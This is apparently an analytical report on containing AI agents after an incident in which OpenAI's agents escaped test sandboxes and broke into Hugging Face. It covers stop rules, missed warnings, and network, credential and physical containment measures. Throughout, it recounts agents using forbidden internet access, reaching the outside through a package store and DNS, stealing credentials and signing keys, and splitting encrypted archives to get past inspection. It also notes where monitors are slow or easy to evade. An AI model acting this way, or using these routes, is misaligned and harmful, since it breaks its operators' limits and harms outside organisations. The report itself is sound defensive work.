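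The base rate also changes quickly. In July, roughly 1,200 agents found the message board, far more than one in 10,000 of those under test. Agents were sharing what they found, so these cases were not independent. One confirmed case should sharply raise the estimate for every other run of the same model, especially on the same task.

The loss may have no obvious upper limit either. If L were $20 billion, the threshold for a stop would fall to 0.002 per cent, which is below the chance of danger in a run chosen at random. Under the rule, the organisation would then have to stop every run. If staff believe that a run could do that much damage, they should decide whether it is safe enough before it starts, rather than after an alert. OpenAI now intends to do this with its safety cases.

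Finally, the person applying the rule may not bear the loss. The run's owner pays C immediately, while much of L may fall on another company, as happened to Hugging Face. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the $20 million loss and the owner ignores their share, the threshold for a stop rises from 2 to 20 per cent, and even the run that both checks flagged would continue.

Competition also discourages stopping a system. OpenAI says that suspending work on its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it suspended the work without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new system at about 20 per cent. These pressures are a good reason to set the thresholds in advance and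 to give the decision to someone other than the run's owner.

### The warnings before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The staff who saw each warning had part of the relevant information, and in most cases someone else in the company had another part.

By 26 May, agents in training were using the package store to reach the internet, partly by drawing on information from the message board. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent taking part in the message board and cases of forbidden internet access, so it had two of the five signals at once. Also on 26 May, agents in unrelated research used exposed login tokens to write to Hugging Face, although OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July breach.

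The team may have lacked a reason to treat the matter as urgent. Nothing had broken, and the first note on the board, from 12 May, was simply "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's report does not name the team or explain whom the team told. The two signals together certainly justified a call to security. It is less clear whether they justified ending a training run, but pausing it to find out how the agents had reached the internet would have been reasonable.

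The next clear warning was the scanning alert of 27 June. The responders who investigated it knew much more than the team had in May, because they had confirmed that the alert was correct and found the agents' messages. They still advised that the run did not need to stop.

The responders may not have known that agents had given themselves administrator accounts in the package store the day before, or that agents had used the store in the same way during ordinary training, where nobody had asked for any hacking. Knowing about the activity during training would have made "it's a hacking test" a much weaker explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders can only guess why the responders gave this advice. On the published facts, the responders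 seem to have identified the behaviour correctly but underestimated the loss it could cause.

The package store became unavailable late on 4 July under heavy traffic from the agents. An outage like this looks at first like an ordinary engineering problem, but on 5 July responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and added programs that could run commands. These showed that someone or something had administrator-level control of the store. Responders took the store offline, preserved its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the two days they also removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the known weak points.

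This repaired the store competently but did not address the models. The main research model had trained while the message board and the internet route existed, and its agents had learned to look for others like them. The leaders in charge of the response still did not understand the message board's significance. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

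Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. By then, working Hugging Face credentials had been on the agents' message board for a week, but nobody at OpenAI had yet connected them to the break-in.

On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package store. Staff knew the activity was abnormal, but they only later traced it to the hacking tests and had no reason yet to link it to Hugging Face. They began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took control of an underlying machine. The stop came too late to help Hugging Face, but an earlier one could have protected much of OpenAI's own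 research cluster.

### Thirty minutes to disprove an alarm

OpenAI's August report says the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions finds something concerning. If responders paged about a severe alert cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

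This reverses the usual burden of proof, because responders to a severe alert can pause a run without evidence that the danger is real. That makes sense if severe alerts are rare and a pause causes little disruption, but it would be absurd for the hundred daily alerts in the example above. OpenAI is also developing thresholds for deciding whether to contain misbehaviour during training immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run. РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that, in the most serious cases, the system can halt the affected work automatically before anyone investigates.

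If responders had applied the 30-minute limits on 19 July, counting from the 12:03 alert, they would have paused the tests by 13:03, before the agents began reading the stored secrets at 14:43. This assumes that responders could have worked out which runs to pause. They may not have been able to, because the alert was about accounts and did not identify a particular test.

The limits leave more time than they appear to, because the clock starts when the monitoring finds the behaviour, which may be some time after it occurs. NDTV Profit reports that the reviewing model checks frontier training runs at the end of each turn and when an agent summarises its earlier work, and that OpenAI is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes between checks. Adding the three intervals gives a worst case of about 90 minutes. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took nearly 13 hours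 to get from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters, but a more capable system might need much less time.

People also have to follow the rule. In September, less than a month after OpenAI published it, the run that reached an outside chatbot continued for about two hours after responders should have paused it, until someone shut it down. The responders did not exactly decide to ignore the rule, since they were counting on the automatic stop, but their confusion delayed the shutdown despite the limit.

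In the same August report, OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. It published no test of this claim until October, when it reported the replay that Business Today describes. In that replay, the alert came soon after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. The July tests ran without these monitors, so adding them is a real improvement in coverage.

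The replay is still weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI carried it out itself, and nobody has published an independent validation. The company built the new monitors after studying this incident, so they were unusually likely to detect it. Recorded agents also can't change their behaviour to avoid a monitor. The 30 hours seem to run from a later escape, because agents first reached the public internet on 8 July, about three days before the breach. If so, we can learn little from the replay about whether the monitors would have caught the earlier escape.

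According to РБК-Украина, analysts from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's security systems and found several weaknesses. But even a perfect monitor can only warn people, and OpenAI's responders already had a correct warning on 27 June.

### Accident or adversary

The right response also depends on the kind of problem. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Where recovery is still possible, he distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones. In accidental cases, control is undermined unintentionally because systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, or because people depend on them too heavily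 to switch them off.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which trigger automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast. A circuit breaker should fail safe, meaning that it disconnects the system if it breaks. 日本時事新聞 describes a similar automatic stop at OpenAI for any model in training that reaches the internet. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in deliberate steps. Each step should stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because the system may adapt and wait for people to relax.

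He also sorts responses into three classes by severity:

| Class | Extent | Against an adversary | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to a single data centre | closer monitoring, isolation of the system | automatic stops, human checkpoints |
| 1 | significant restrictions on networks or computing | network shutdowns, denial of computing power | emergency shutdowns by regulators |
| 2 | widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | cutting power and production | shutdowns across several countries |

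An organisation dealing with its own suspect system will nearly always be in Class 0. The higher classes mainly show that C can be enormous too. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 response to disrupt food, water and medical supplies for perhaps billions of people, and he would reserve it for cases where humanity was about to lose control altogether. A false alarm at that level would itself be a catastrophe, so he considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 responses.

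Gruetzemacher's framework deliberately leaves out detection and verification, so it can help a responder choose a measure but not judge whether an alert is right. Its distinction between accident and adversary is also hard to apply in the first hour. OpenAI's agents were pursuing better test results, and nothing in the published record suggests that they were trying to overthrow anyone's authority. Their unplanned cooperation resembles one of his examples of an accident, but they also got round new restrictions, which is his main reason for treating adversaries differently.

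Responders can ask whether the system has found a way round a measure that previously stopped it, instead of trying to judge its motive. If it has, they should keep restrictions in place until they have checked that the danger is gone. In early July OpenAI treated the damaged package store much like a routine fault, repairing it and resuming the tests on 7 July. The agents got round the repairs within about a day and broke into Hugging Face about three days later, on 11 July.

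## Containing a system through its computers, networks and credentials

OpenAI's repairs in early July failed because its agents found a weakness in the package store that nobody had blocked. Any single containment measure leaves some routes open, so responders usually need several.

The steps below are in a workable order. Stopping the runs and cutting outbound access come first because they stop ongoing harm and staff can reverse them fairly easily. The times are rough and assume the necessary tools already exist.

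| Measure | What it stops | How soon it works | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End or freeze the runs | the agents' next actions | seconds to minutes | the work in progress | programs and accounts the agents created, and other runs |
| Cut outbound access | attacks on outsiders, data leaving | minutes | the work of everyone on the cluster | movement inside the network, and anything already outside |
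| Revoke credentials | further logins | minutes for one, days for hundreds | every job that shares them | open sessions, and routes that need no credential |
| Isolate machines and shared services | spread between machines, messages between runs | minutes to hours | everyone who relies on the service | copies of tools and notes kept elsewhere |
| Restrict the weights | new copies of the model | hours to days | research on that model family | copies already running or taken |
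| Preserve evidence | loss of the record | minutes to days | storage and staff time | everything, since it contains nothing |

The order of these steps should depend on the danger. If the system or a person seems to be copying the weights, restricting access to the weights is as urgent as cutting outbound connections. A team can take some of the steps at the same time.

### Ending, freezing or watching a run

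Ending a run is the fastest option. Control Room cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds, and Raj reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The drawback of ending a run is that it normally discards the sandbox and its working memory, which may hold things that exist nowhere else, such as a program the agent never saved to disk or a key it had decrypted. Laboratories usually keep a record of the agent's reasoning and actions outside the sandbox, but investigators can't always tell from that record what a program did after the agent started it.

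Responders can freeze a run, which preserves its memory, by withholding the model's output. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a tool that can pause a job as well as stop it. The agent then can't take another step, although programs it has already started may keep running. Responders can also suspend the virtual machine around the sandbox, which halts everything inside and lets staff save the memory to a file. It makes sense to withhold output first, because that works on a whole job at once, and then suspend the machines.

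If each sandbox has 16 gigabytes of memory, saving one is trivial, but saving 1,200 (about the number of agents that found the message board in July) would take about 19 terabytes. Frozen runs also tie up hardware, and somebody may resume one by mistake. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the runs that raised alerts and a few dozen chosen at random, and end the rest.

For a training run, the nearest equivalent is to save a checkpoint and stop. Stopping without saving loses all the training since the last checkpoint, which may be worth a lot of money, but saving creates another copy of a suspect model to guard.

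The remaining option is to let the run continue while staff watch it. Security teams sometimes do this with human intruders, to find every foothold before acting. The case for it is much weaker with an AI agent, because staff can read its recorded reasoning and can freeze the run to study it without time pressure. Watching also gives the agents more time to act. On 29 June, two days after OpenAI's responders let the hacking test continue, agents began running commands through programs they had installed in the package store.

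Letting a run continue is therefore rarely defensible if the system can reach anything outside. It might be acceptable in a sandbox with no outbound access, shared services or valuable credentials, if a responder can stop the run within seconds. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more cautious approach to a model that staff were already using. When the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, OpenAI paused access to it, and restored limited access only after adding monitoring of entire sessions.

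On 30 July, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts activity into acceptable and suspicious, which the company has since added to its tests. If a model probes its environment aggressively, tries to escape or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task may lose some evidence, but preventing an attack justifies that loss. The classifier can't block activity it fails to detect, so responders still need the other measures.

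### Cutting outbound access

Cutting outbound access mainly protects people outside the organisation. A responder can cut it off in minutes if all traffic leaves through one controlled gateway, but if every cluster has its own outbound connections, finding them all may take hours.

Blocking a system's direct connections is not enough if it can reach the internet through another service. On 9 July one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. According to OpenAI, the outbound controls refused the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package store, which was allowed to connect.

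Responders therefore need to cut the connections of every service the system can use. These include package stores, web page caches and DNS, the service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. DNS is easier to overlook than the others because people rarely think of it as a way out. Business Today reports that a DNS misconfiguration gave the research model its route to the internet in September.

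The measure disrupts everyone on the cluster. Downloads fail, and jobs that save their results elsewhere may crash. It could also cut off the responders' own monitoring and remote access if they use the same gateway, which is worth checking in a drill. Checking whether the repaired barriers can be trusted may be far more disruptive. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape.

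Cutting outbound access does nothing about what has already left, such as the remote-control program on Hugging Face's servers. Agents could also have kept moving around OpenAI's network.

### Why revoking credentials comes third

A system that still has a working route can often get another credential. OpenAI's agents got new credentials after responders revoked their old ones in early July, because the rebuilt package store still answered some unauthenticated requests. On 9 July, the store responded to such requests by issuing access tokens that were valid for a year.

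Those tokens did not give administrator rights, and the agents' next attempts to get those rights failed. On 13 July agents stole the store's signing key. A service may check only a token's signature, without looking up the holder on a list, so anyone with the key can make new tokens that the service will accept. Cancelling old tokens therefore achieves little. The organisation has to replace the key, which also invalidates legitimate users' tokens.

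Agents can also steal replacement credentials. The agents that read 956 stored secrets on 19 July could have taken any new credentials that responders stored in the same place.

Once the routes are closed, staff have more time to work through the list. At five minutes each, replacing 956 credentials would take one person about 80 hours. The most urgent are those that control the responders' own tools. In July these included the credentials of the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders would want replacements ready before revoking those, or the monitoring might stop. Credentials for other companies' systems come next, although usually only their owners can revoke them.

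When revoking a credential takes seconds but closing the route takes hours, it is sensible to revoke first, as long as nobody then treats the system as contained. Some services check a credential only at login, so a session that is already open may continue until someone ends it.

### Isolating machines and shared services

Isolating a machine means blocking its connections to other machines. Staff can unplug its network cable if the network controls are no longer trustworthy. Isolation stops the AI system from spreading, but only if responders know which machines it has already reached. They should normally leave an isolated machine powered on, because switching it off erases its working memory.

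Shared services deserve more attention than single machines because they connect runs that are supposed to be separate. In July, isolating a hundred sandboxes one by one would have been less effective than cutting them all off from the package store. Agents had also used the store to tamper with software that other jobs might fetch. On 9 July they replaced a trusted software image in its cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job downloaded or ran it, but responders can't know this during an incident, so they should suspect every machine that has recently fetched something from a compromised service.

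The disruption from taking a service offline depends on how many people need it. Thousands of programming tasks may need a package store, so there is strong pressure to bring it back quickly. OpenAI opened a security incident over the store at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt version online at 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. On 20 July it blocked access from the research sandboxes, and it later removed the store from that environment. Cutting off access was slower and more disruptive than rebuilding the store but was clearly the better choice, though responders had much more evidence by then.

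Isolating the store would not have removed the agents' account on another company's platform, where they kept tools and credentials between 9 and 13 July. Agents that can reach such an account can use it to resume their work, which is another reason to cut outbound access early.

### Restricting the weights and limiting outbound data

Restricting the weights means letting as few people and programs as possible read the files. This prevents everyone else from starting new copies of the suspect model or taking one away. The restriction should also cover permission to change the files, because a system that could write to the stored weights might alter its successors. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists sabotage and manipulation of the company's models alongside theft.

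A model that is already running has its weights loaded in memory, so restricting access to the weight files doesn't stop it. Re-encrypting the files with new keys makes stolen keys useless for opening them, but doesn't protect copies that someone has already decrypted. Researchers who need the models for legitimate work lose access too, possibly for weeks.

Limiting how fast data can leave is a separate protection, which slows the theft of a model's weights because they are so large. If the weights occupy 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, sending them would take about 23 days. The limit would not protect a 1-kilobyte credential, which could be sent in a thousandth of a second.

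The table compares these with two private files that agents took during the July incident, a 16-megabyte archive and a 731-megabyte file.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 1 kilobyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential | 1 kilobyte | 0.001 seconds | 1 second |
| The private archive | 16 megabytes | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| The larger private file | 731 megabytes | 12 minutes | 8.5 days |
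| The weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 63 years |

A rate limit therefore protects weights well but does little to stop small messages. Even a limit a thousand times stricter, which would make most ordinary work impossible, would let a credential out in one second. Only blocking all connections to places where an agent could send credentials protects them reliably. Inspecting outgoing data may not help, because agents encrypted the 16-megabyte archive and split it into five parts before uploading it.

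The limit also has to apply to the organisation's total traffic. If each of 1,200 agents had its own limit of 1 megabyte a second, together they could send 2 terabytes in about 28 minutes. Slowing the transfer to 23 days helps only if somebody notices it in that time. OpenAI says its new network protections include detection of unusual volumes of data.

### Keeping the evidence

Responders collect evidence last, but they have to avoid destroying it in the earlier steps. They can preserve it by freezing a run, or by disabling a storage area instead of deleting it, as OpenAI did with the agents' message areas on 20 July.

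Preserved files were important to the response itself. By 20 July, OpenAI had found the agents' account on the outside platform and begun to preserve its files before removing the public ones. The files included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them in its own response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also seen the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store while investigating. If responders had deleted the files without preserving them, the two companies might have taken longer to realise that they were investigating the same attack.

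Evidence left in place can also help the next agent, as the leftover key material did on 19 July. Anyone on the network could read the part of the store that held the material without identifying themselves. Investigators should copy such material to storage that no agent can reach, then remove the original. They should assume that any key in it still works until someone replaces that key.

### The shutdown of 20 to 25 July

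OpenAI's largest containment effort began on the evening of 19 July and used all of these measures. The last column of the table is partly inferred, because OpenAI's technical report does not systematically separate existing tools from improvised steps.

| When (UTC) | What responders did | Prepared or improvised |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 | Began stopping the active hacking tests | Prepared, though apparently without one switch for all of them |
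| First hours of 20 July | Ended six units (groups of programs) that models had created on the cluster, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts | Improvised from ordinary administration tools |
| 20 July | Blocked the hacking test from starting at all | Probably prepared |
| 20 July | Denied outbound access to all research sandbox jobs at first, deleted private links to the web cache and blocked the package store | Network controls existed, but the combination was new |
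| 20 July | Required a small virtual machine around every such job | The rule was new, and the technology probably was not |
| By 23 July | Reported all jobs using the suspect model family shut down, and locked the weights | Largely improvised |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it | A decision by people, carried out with existing tools |

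Responders could stop the named test within hours, but stopping the model family took more than three days from the first stop, and even then they missed a checkpoint. The model family probably took longer because jobs using it may be scattered across many teams, whereas a test is listed by name.

Ending the runs left some access in place overnight. An agent had created an administrator account in the package store at 16:48 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests 49 minutes later but did not delete the account until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours into the shutdown. Nothing in the published record suggests that anyone used the account before then, but an agent whose run was still going might have been able to.

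Responders also appear to have removed the 22 accounts before they denied outbound access to every job. This order was risky because other jobs using the suspect model family were still running. But it was understandable, because administrator accounts in a compromised service are an obvious danger and cutting off the whole research environment affects everyone in it.

OpenAI suspended research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This stopped more than was necessary, but it made up for some of the company's missing preparation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly. A broad stop like this is disruptive, but responders can impose it without knowing which job is at fault, so it may be the best option available to an organisation with a poor inventory.

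### Measures to install beforehand

A responder can't build a new network boundary during an emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they installed stronger barriers in 2026. Most public information about these barriers comes from the companies themselves, which have an interest in showing that they have dealt with the problem.

**Virtual-machine isolation.** Many sandboxes are containers, which are separate from one another but share the core of the host machine's operating system. A flaw in that core can let an agent escape its container into the host, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July through a publicly known flaw. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent that takes control of it still faces another barrier before reaching the host. Responders can also suspend and save the whole virtual machine.

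OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, and for software that a model's output could compromise, such as a program that grades its answers. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and has its unreleased models try to break out. Stronger isolation can also fail. OpenAI's October account of attacks by its testing agents includes escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

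An organisation can **block outbound traffic by default** and list the few exceptions, rather than listing forbidden destinations. In an emergency, responders then have only a short list of exceptions to remove. Anthropic says it has configured its computing clusters this way. OpenAI is limiting its research clusters to approved destinations, and high-risk jobs may use only a controlled service that holds cached copies of internet content. According to IT之家, OpenAI no longer connects its frontier training environments to the live internet.

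OpenAI says it controls the network connections of high-risk jobs at two layers, the sandbox and the wider cluster. If an agent takes over the sandbox's controls, the cluster should still block forbidden connections. The second layer helps only if the agent can't change both with the same credential, so OpenAI has added controls meant to stop a job or a compromised service from altering its own network boundary. Agents had done roughly that on 19 July, when they opened connections between internal systems and the internet.

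On many internal networks, a service trusts a request because it comes from inside the network, so an agent that has taken over one machine can call on many others. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. If each run also has its own identity, responders can cut off one run without disrupting the rest, which they can't do when runs share a credential. An agent that steals a service's credential can still impersonate that service, so these measures make revocation more precise but don't replace it.

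**Tripwires** are fake credentials, files or services that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. OpenAI says it is adding them, along with automated probes that regularly test whether controls still work. Tripwires are attractive because they rarely give false alarms. In the earlier example, one of 10,000 daily runs is dangerous. If a tripwire caught only 30 per cent of dangerous runs but wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about three-quarters of its alerts would be correct, compared with under 1 per cent for the example's monitor.

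An alert that reliable could justify stopping a run automatically. The figures are invented, though, and a system that suspects a trap may avoid it. Still, OpenAI's agents collected credentials so freely in July that they would probably have collected a few fake ones too.

This work takes a lot of labour. Anthropic began its effort in April and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and retired some shared internal services. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

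Anthropic acknowledges that the effort failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The three incidents it reported on 30 July happened in another organisation's test environment, where somebody had left internet access open by mistake, so stronger firewalls at Anthropic would not have prevented them. Anthropic admits it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

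Anthropic later searched the records of its own recent tests. In tests that used its sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources, but it did find configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these led to damage outside. Configuration mistakes may therefore be a more common problem than broken isolation, and checking for them takes much less work than building a better virtual machine.

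Anthropic now asks outside organisations that run hacking tests on its less restricted models to verify the sandbox before every test. By default, the sandbox should allow only one outside connection, to the service that provides the model's output, and the keys for that service should be stored outside the sandbox. Anthropic presumably controls the other end of that connection, so it should be able to cut off the model even without access to the tester's machines.

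## What physical security can add

Most software containment works by sending an instruction to a computer. An AI system with administrator rights over that computer may be able to ignore or reverse the instruction, and OpenAI's agents held such rights over a research cluster on 19 July. Unplugging the cluster's network or power cables works whatever the agents have changed, because no program can plug them back in.

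However, many controls that look physical are run by computers. A server often controls the door locks and cameras, and staff can switch off many power strips over the network. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators turn the main machine on and off remotely. It keeps running while the server is off, and whoever controls it can switch the server back on, so a shutdown command is weaker than opening a circuit breaker by hand. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), lists these controllers among the threats to an AI data centre.

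The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling to later work, so a laboratory can't yet use it for advice on switching off a data hall.

### Doors, cables and disks

The times and staff numbers below are rough estimates for a hall of about 200 racks (cabinets of servers) at a site that has prepared.

| Measure | How it works | Time | What else it disrupts | Staff |
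|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled entry | Locks, guards and a two-person rule keep anyone from being alone with the machines | constant; minutes to close the hall to everyone | repairs and deliveries | a guard at each entrance, two technicians |
| Pull the outside links | Data has no cable to leave by | 5 to 15 minutes | everyone who uses the site remotely | one person who knows the cables |
| One-way link | Data can travel in only one direction | weeks to install, then constant | anything that needs a reply | none in an emergency |
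| Separate management network | Staff control machines over their own cables and switches | months to install, then minutes | nothing until staff use it | one or two engineers |
| Power off a rack | Open its breakers | 1 to 5 minutes | jobs on that rack, and larger jobs that include it | one or two technicians |
| Power off a hall | Open the breakers between the backup batteries and the racks | seconds in an emergency, 15 to 30 minutes in good order | everything in the hall, for a day or more | two technicians, one trained on the power system |
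| Power off a site | Do the same in every hall and stop the generators | 30 minutes to several hours | all work at the site, for days | four or more |
| Lock away disks | No machine can read them | minutes for one, days for a hall | jobs that need the data | two people and a written record |

The two-person rule makes it harder for one dishonest employee to copy weights or tamper with a machine unseen. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), would require two people with the highest clearance to be present in the most protected areas at all times. Anyone without that clearance would need a continuous escort.

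The two-person rule is expensive and can slow an emergency response. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes about ten employees, allowing for leave and training. NIST's general guidance, which the draft quotes, tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people's approval when safety depends on an immediate response. A sensible compromise is to let one person disconnect a machine but require two to reconnect it. The cabinet where the outside cables enter could also be placed outside the protected room, locked and alarmed, so that a lone guard can reach it.

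Pulling out one cable may not disconnect a data centre, because data centres often have two or more connections that enter the building at different points, and traffic moves to another when one fails. There may also be a separate line for the building's own equipment, or a mobile modem that an engineer installed for emergencies. The person pulling the cables needs a current diagram and clear labels. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices from the protected areas, which would remove one kind of connection that could be missed.

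Disconnection also leaves everything inside the building running, including any agents that are exchanging messages or taking over machines there.

One-way links can protect monitoring logs from later tampering. The usual device, a data diode, has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with no path for light to return. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, recommends using such links to send the logs to a separate, otherwise disconnected network. An agent with full control of the sending machine could still write false entries, but it couldn't alter those already sent.

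A diode pointed inwards can bring software packages into a closed network without letting anything out. This would have blocked the indirect path through OpenAI's package store, but it would have been less convenient. The store fetched packages on demand during tasks, which requires sending requests out of the network. With a diode, staff would have to choose the packages in advance and send them in.

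A separate management network lets engineers control machines after someone has cut the ordinary network. For example, engineers can save a machine's memory or turn off 50 racks without walking to each one. But an agent that reached this network could do the same, or turn machines back on. Staff should therefore use it only from dedicated computers, and no research job should have credentials for it.

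### Switching off the power

Data centres are hard to switch off because they are designed to keep running through a power cut. If somebody cuts the mains supply, batteries take over at once and generators start soon afterwards. To shut the servers down, staff have to open the breakers between the batteries and the servers, or press an emergency button that does this. At a very large site they should also warn the electricity supplier, since a sudden drop in demand of hundreds of megawatts can disturb the grid.

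Turning off a machine erases the evidence in its working memory. If the only key to an encrypted disk was in memory, investigators may lose the disk's contents too. Files on unencrypted disks survive, including any programs the agent set to run at startup, so staff should restart from clean disks and lock the old ones away as evidence.

Cost is another reason to hesitate, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that lost computing time complicates containment decisions. If a hall has 10,000 AI chips, each worth $3 an hour, losing them for a day costs $720,000. In the earlier example, where acting would prevent $10 million of harm, the chance of danger would have to exceed 7 per cent to justify that cost, compared with 2 per cent for stopping a run.

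Responders should therefore normally disconnect the system first and leave the power on while they save the evidence. They should cut the power immediately if it is destroying data or equipment inside the building, or if they can't be sure they have found every connection.

### What the strictest security level asks of a building

RAND's report defines five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. Each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

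| Level | Should stop | What it asks of the building |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | an ordinary cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | most opportunistic professionals | guards, entry only with authorisation, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | two locked or staffed barriers on every route in, frequent sweeps for intruders, machines not shared with other organisations |
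| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | at least a separate room, no phones or laptops near the machines, no entry even for a pair without further approval |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | several armed guards at all times, nobody alone with the system, frequent inspections for hidden devices |

At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network or inside tamper-proof hardware. In 2024, RAND knew of no such hardware. It expected laboratories to train models and do some research on the isolated network, and to use the hardware to serve customers. Until the hardware exists, a laboratory that completely disconnects a model can keep studying it but can't sell access to it over the internet.

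Thiergart and colleagues describe the building in more detail. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, generally without windows. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind them. Shielding blocks radio signals between the equipment and the outside. Where protected material is accessible outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes.

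Machines with direct access to the weights would sit in enclaves, and each enclave would be confined to one site. Large data transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit co-led by Lisa Thiergart. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said the group wanted to make SL5 possible for American laboratories within three years. The March 2026 draft aims for 2028 or 2029, after which a laboratory should be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings and hardware because nobody can add them at short notice.

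No laboratory seems to have published evidence that it has reached SL5. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head contributed to the SL5 draft, but they may not endorse all of it, and their companies may not meet it. Even SL3, the middle level, may lack a settled standard. A NIST (2026) workshop agenda includes a talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on the SL5 draft.

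It is also unclear how much the strictest measures would achieve. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Keeping thieves out and keeping a model in

RAND's security levels measure protection against theft, so a laboratory could meet every requirement for SL5 and still have no quick way to stop a model that was damaging its own cluster. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists physical threats from planted devices to armed break-ins and military takeover. An AI system could carry out these threats only with people or machines to act for it.

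*SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. It says that defences against hostile states would also help considerably against such a model, though this version of the standard contains no measures designed specifically for one.

| Measure | Against a thief | Against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks, two-person rule | strong protection | indirect: they hinder anyone acting on its behalf |
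| Radio shielding | prevents eavesdropping from outside | little effect |
| Hardware limit on outbound data | slows theft of the weights over the network | slows copying itself out, but lets short messages through |
| Disconnection | prevents theft over the network | prevents attacks on outsiders, but not damage inside |
| One-way link for logs | preserves the record | preserves the record |
| Power-off | little effect on someone who can take the disks | stops it on those machines |
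| Locked disk storage | makes disks harder to steal | prevents a restart from those disks |

The hardware limit is probably the best of the measures that serve both purposes. RAND suggests enforcing it at SL4 with equipment such as low-capacity cables, so that the data leaving in a year can't exceed about 5 per cent of the weights' size. For a 2-terabyte model, that is about 3 kilobytes a second. An agent with administrator rights could change a limit set in software, but not the capacity of a cable.

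One reason for such a strict limit is RAND's warning that a thief may not need all of the weights or their full precision. RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the whole. At 1 megabyte a second, stealing a complete 2-terabyte model would take 23 days, but stealing a useful copy might take only a little over two. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over these limits, and some thought them both ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

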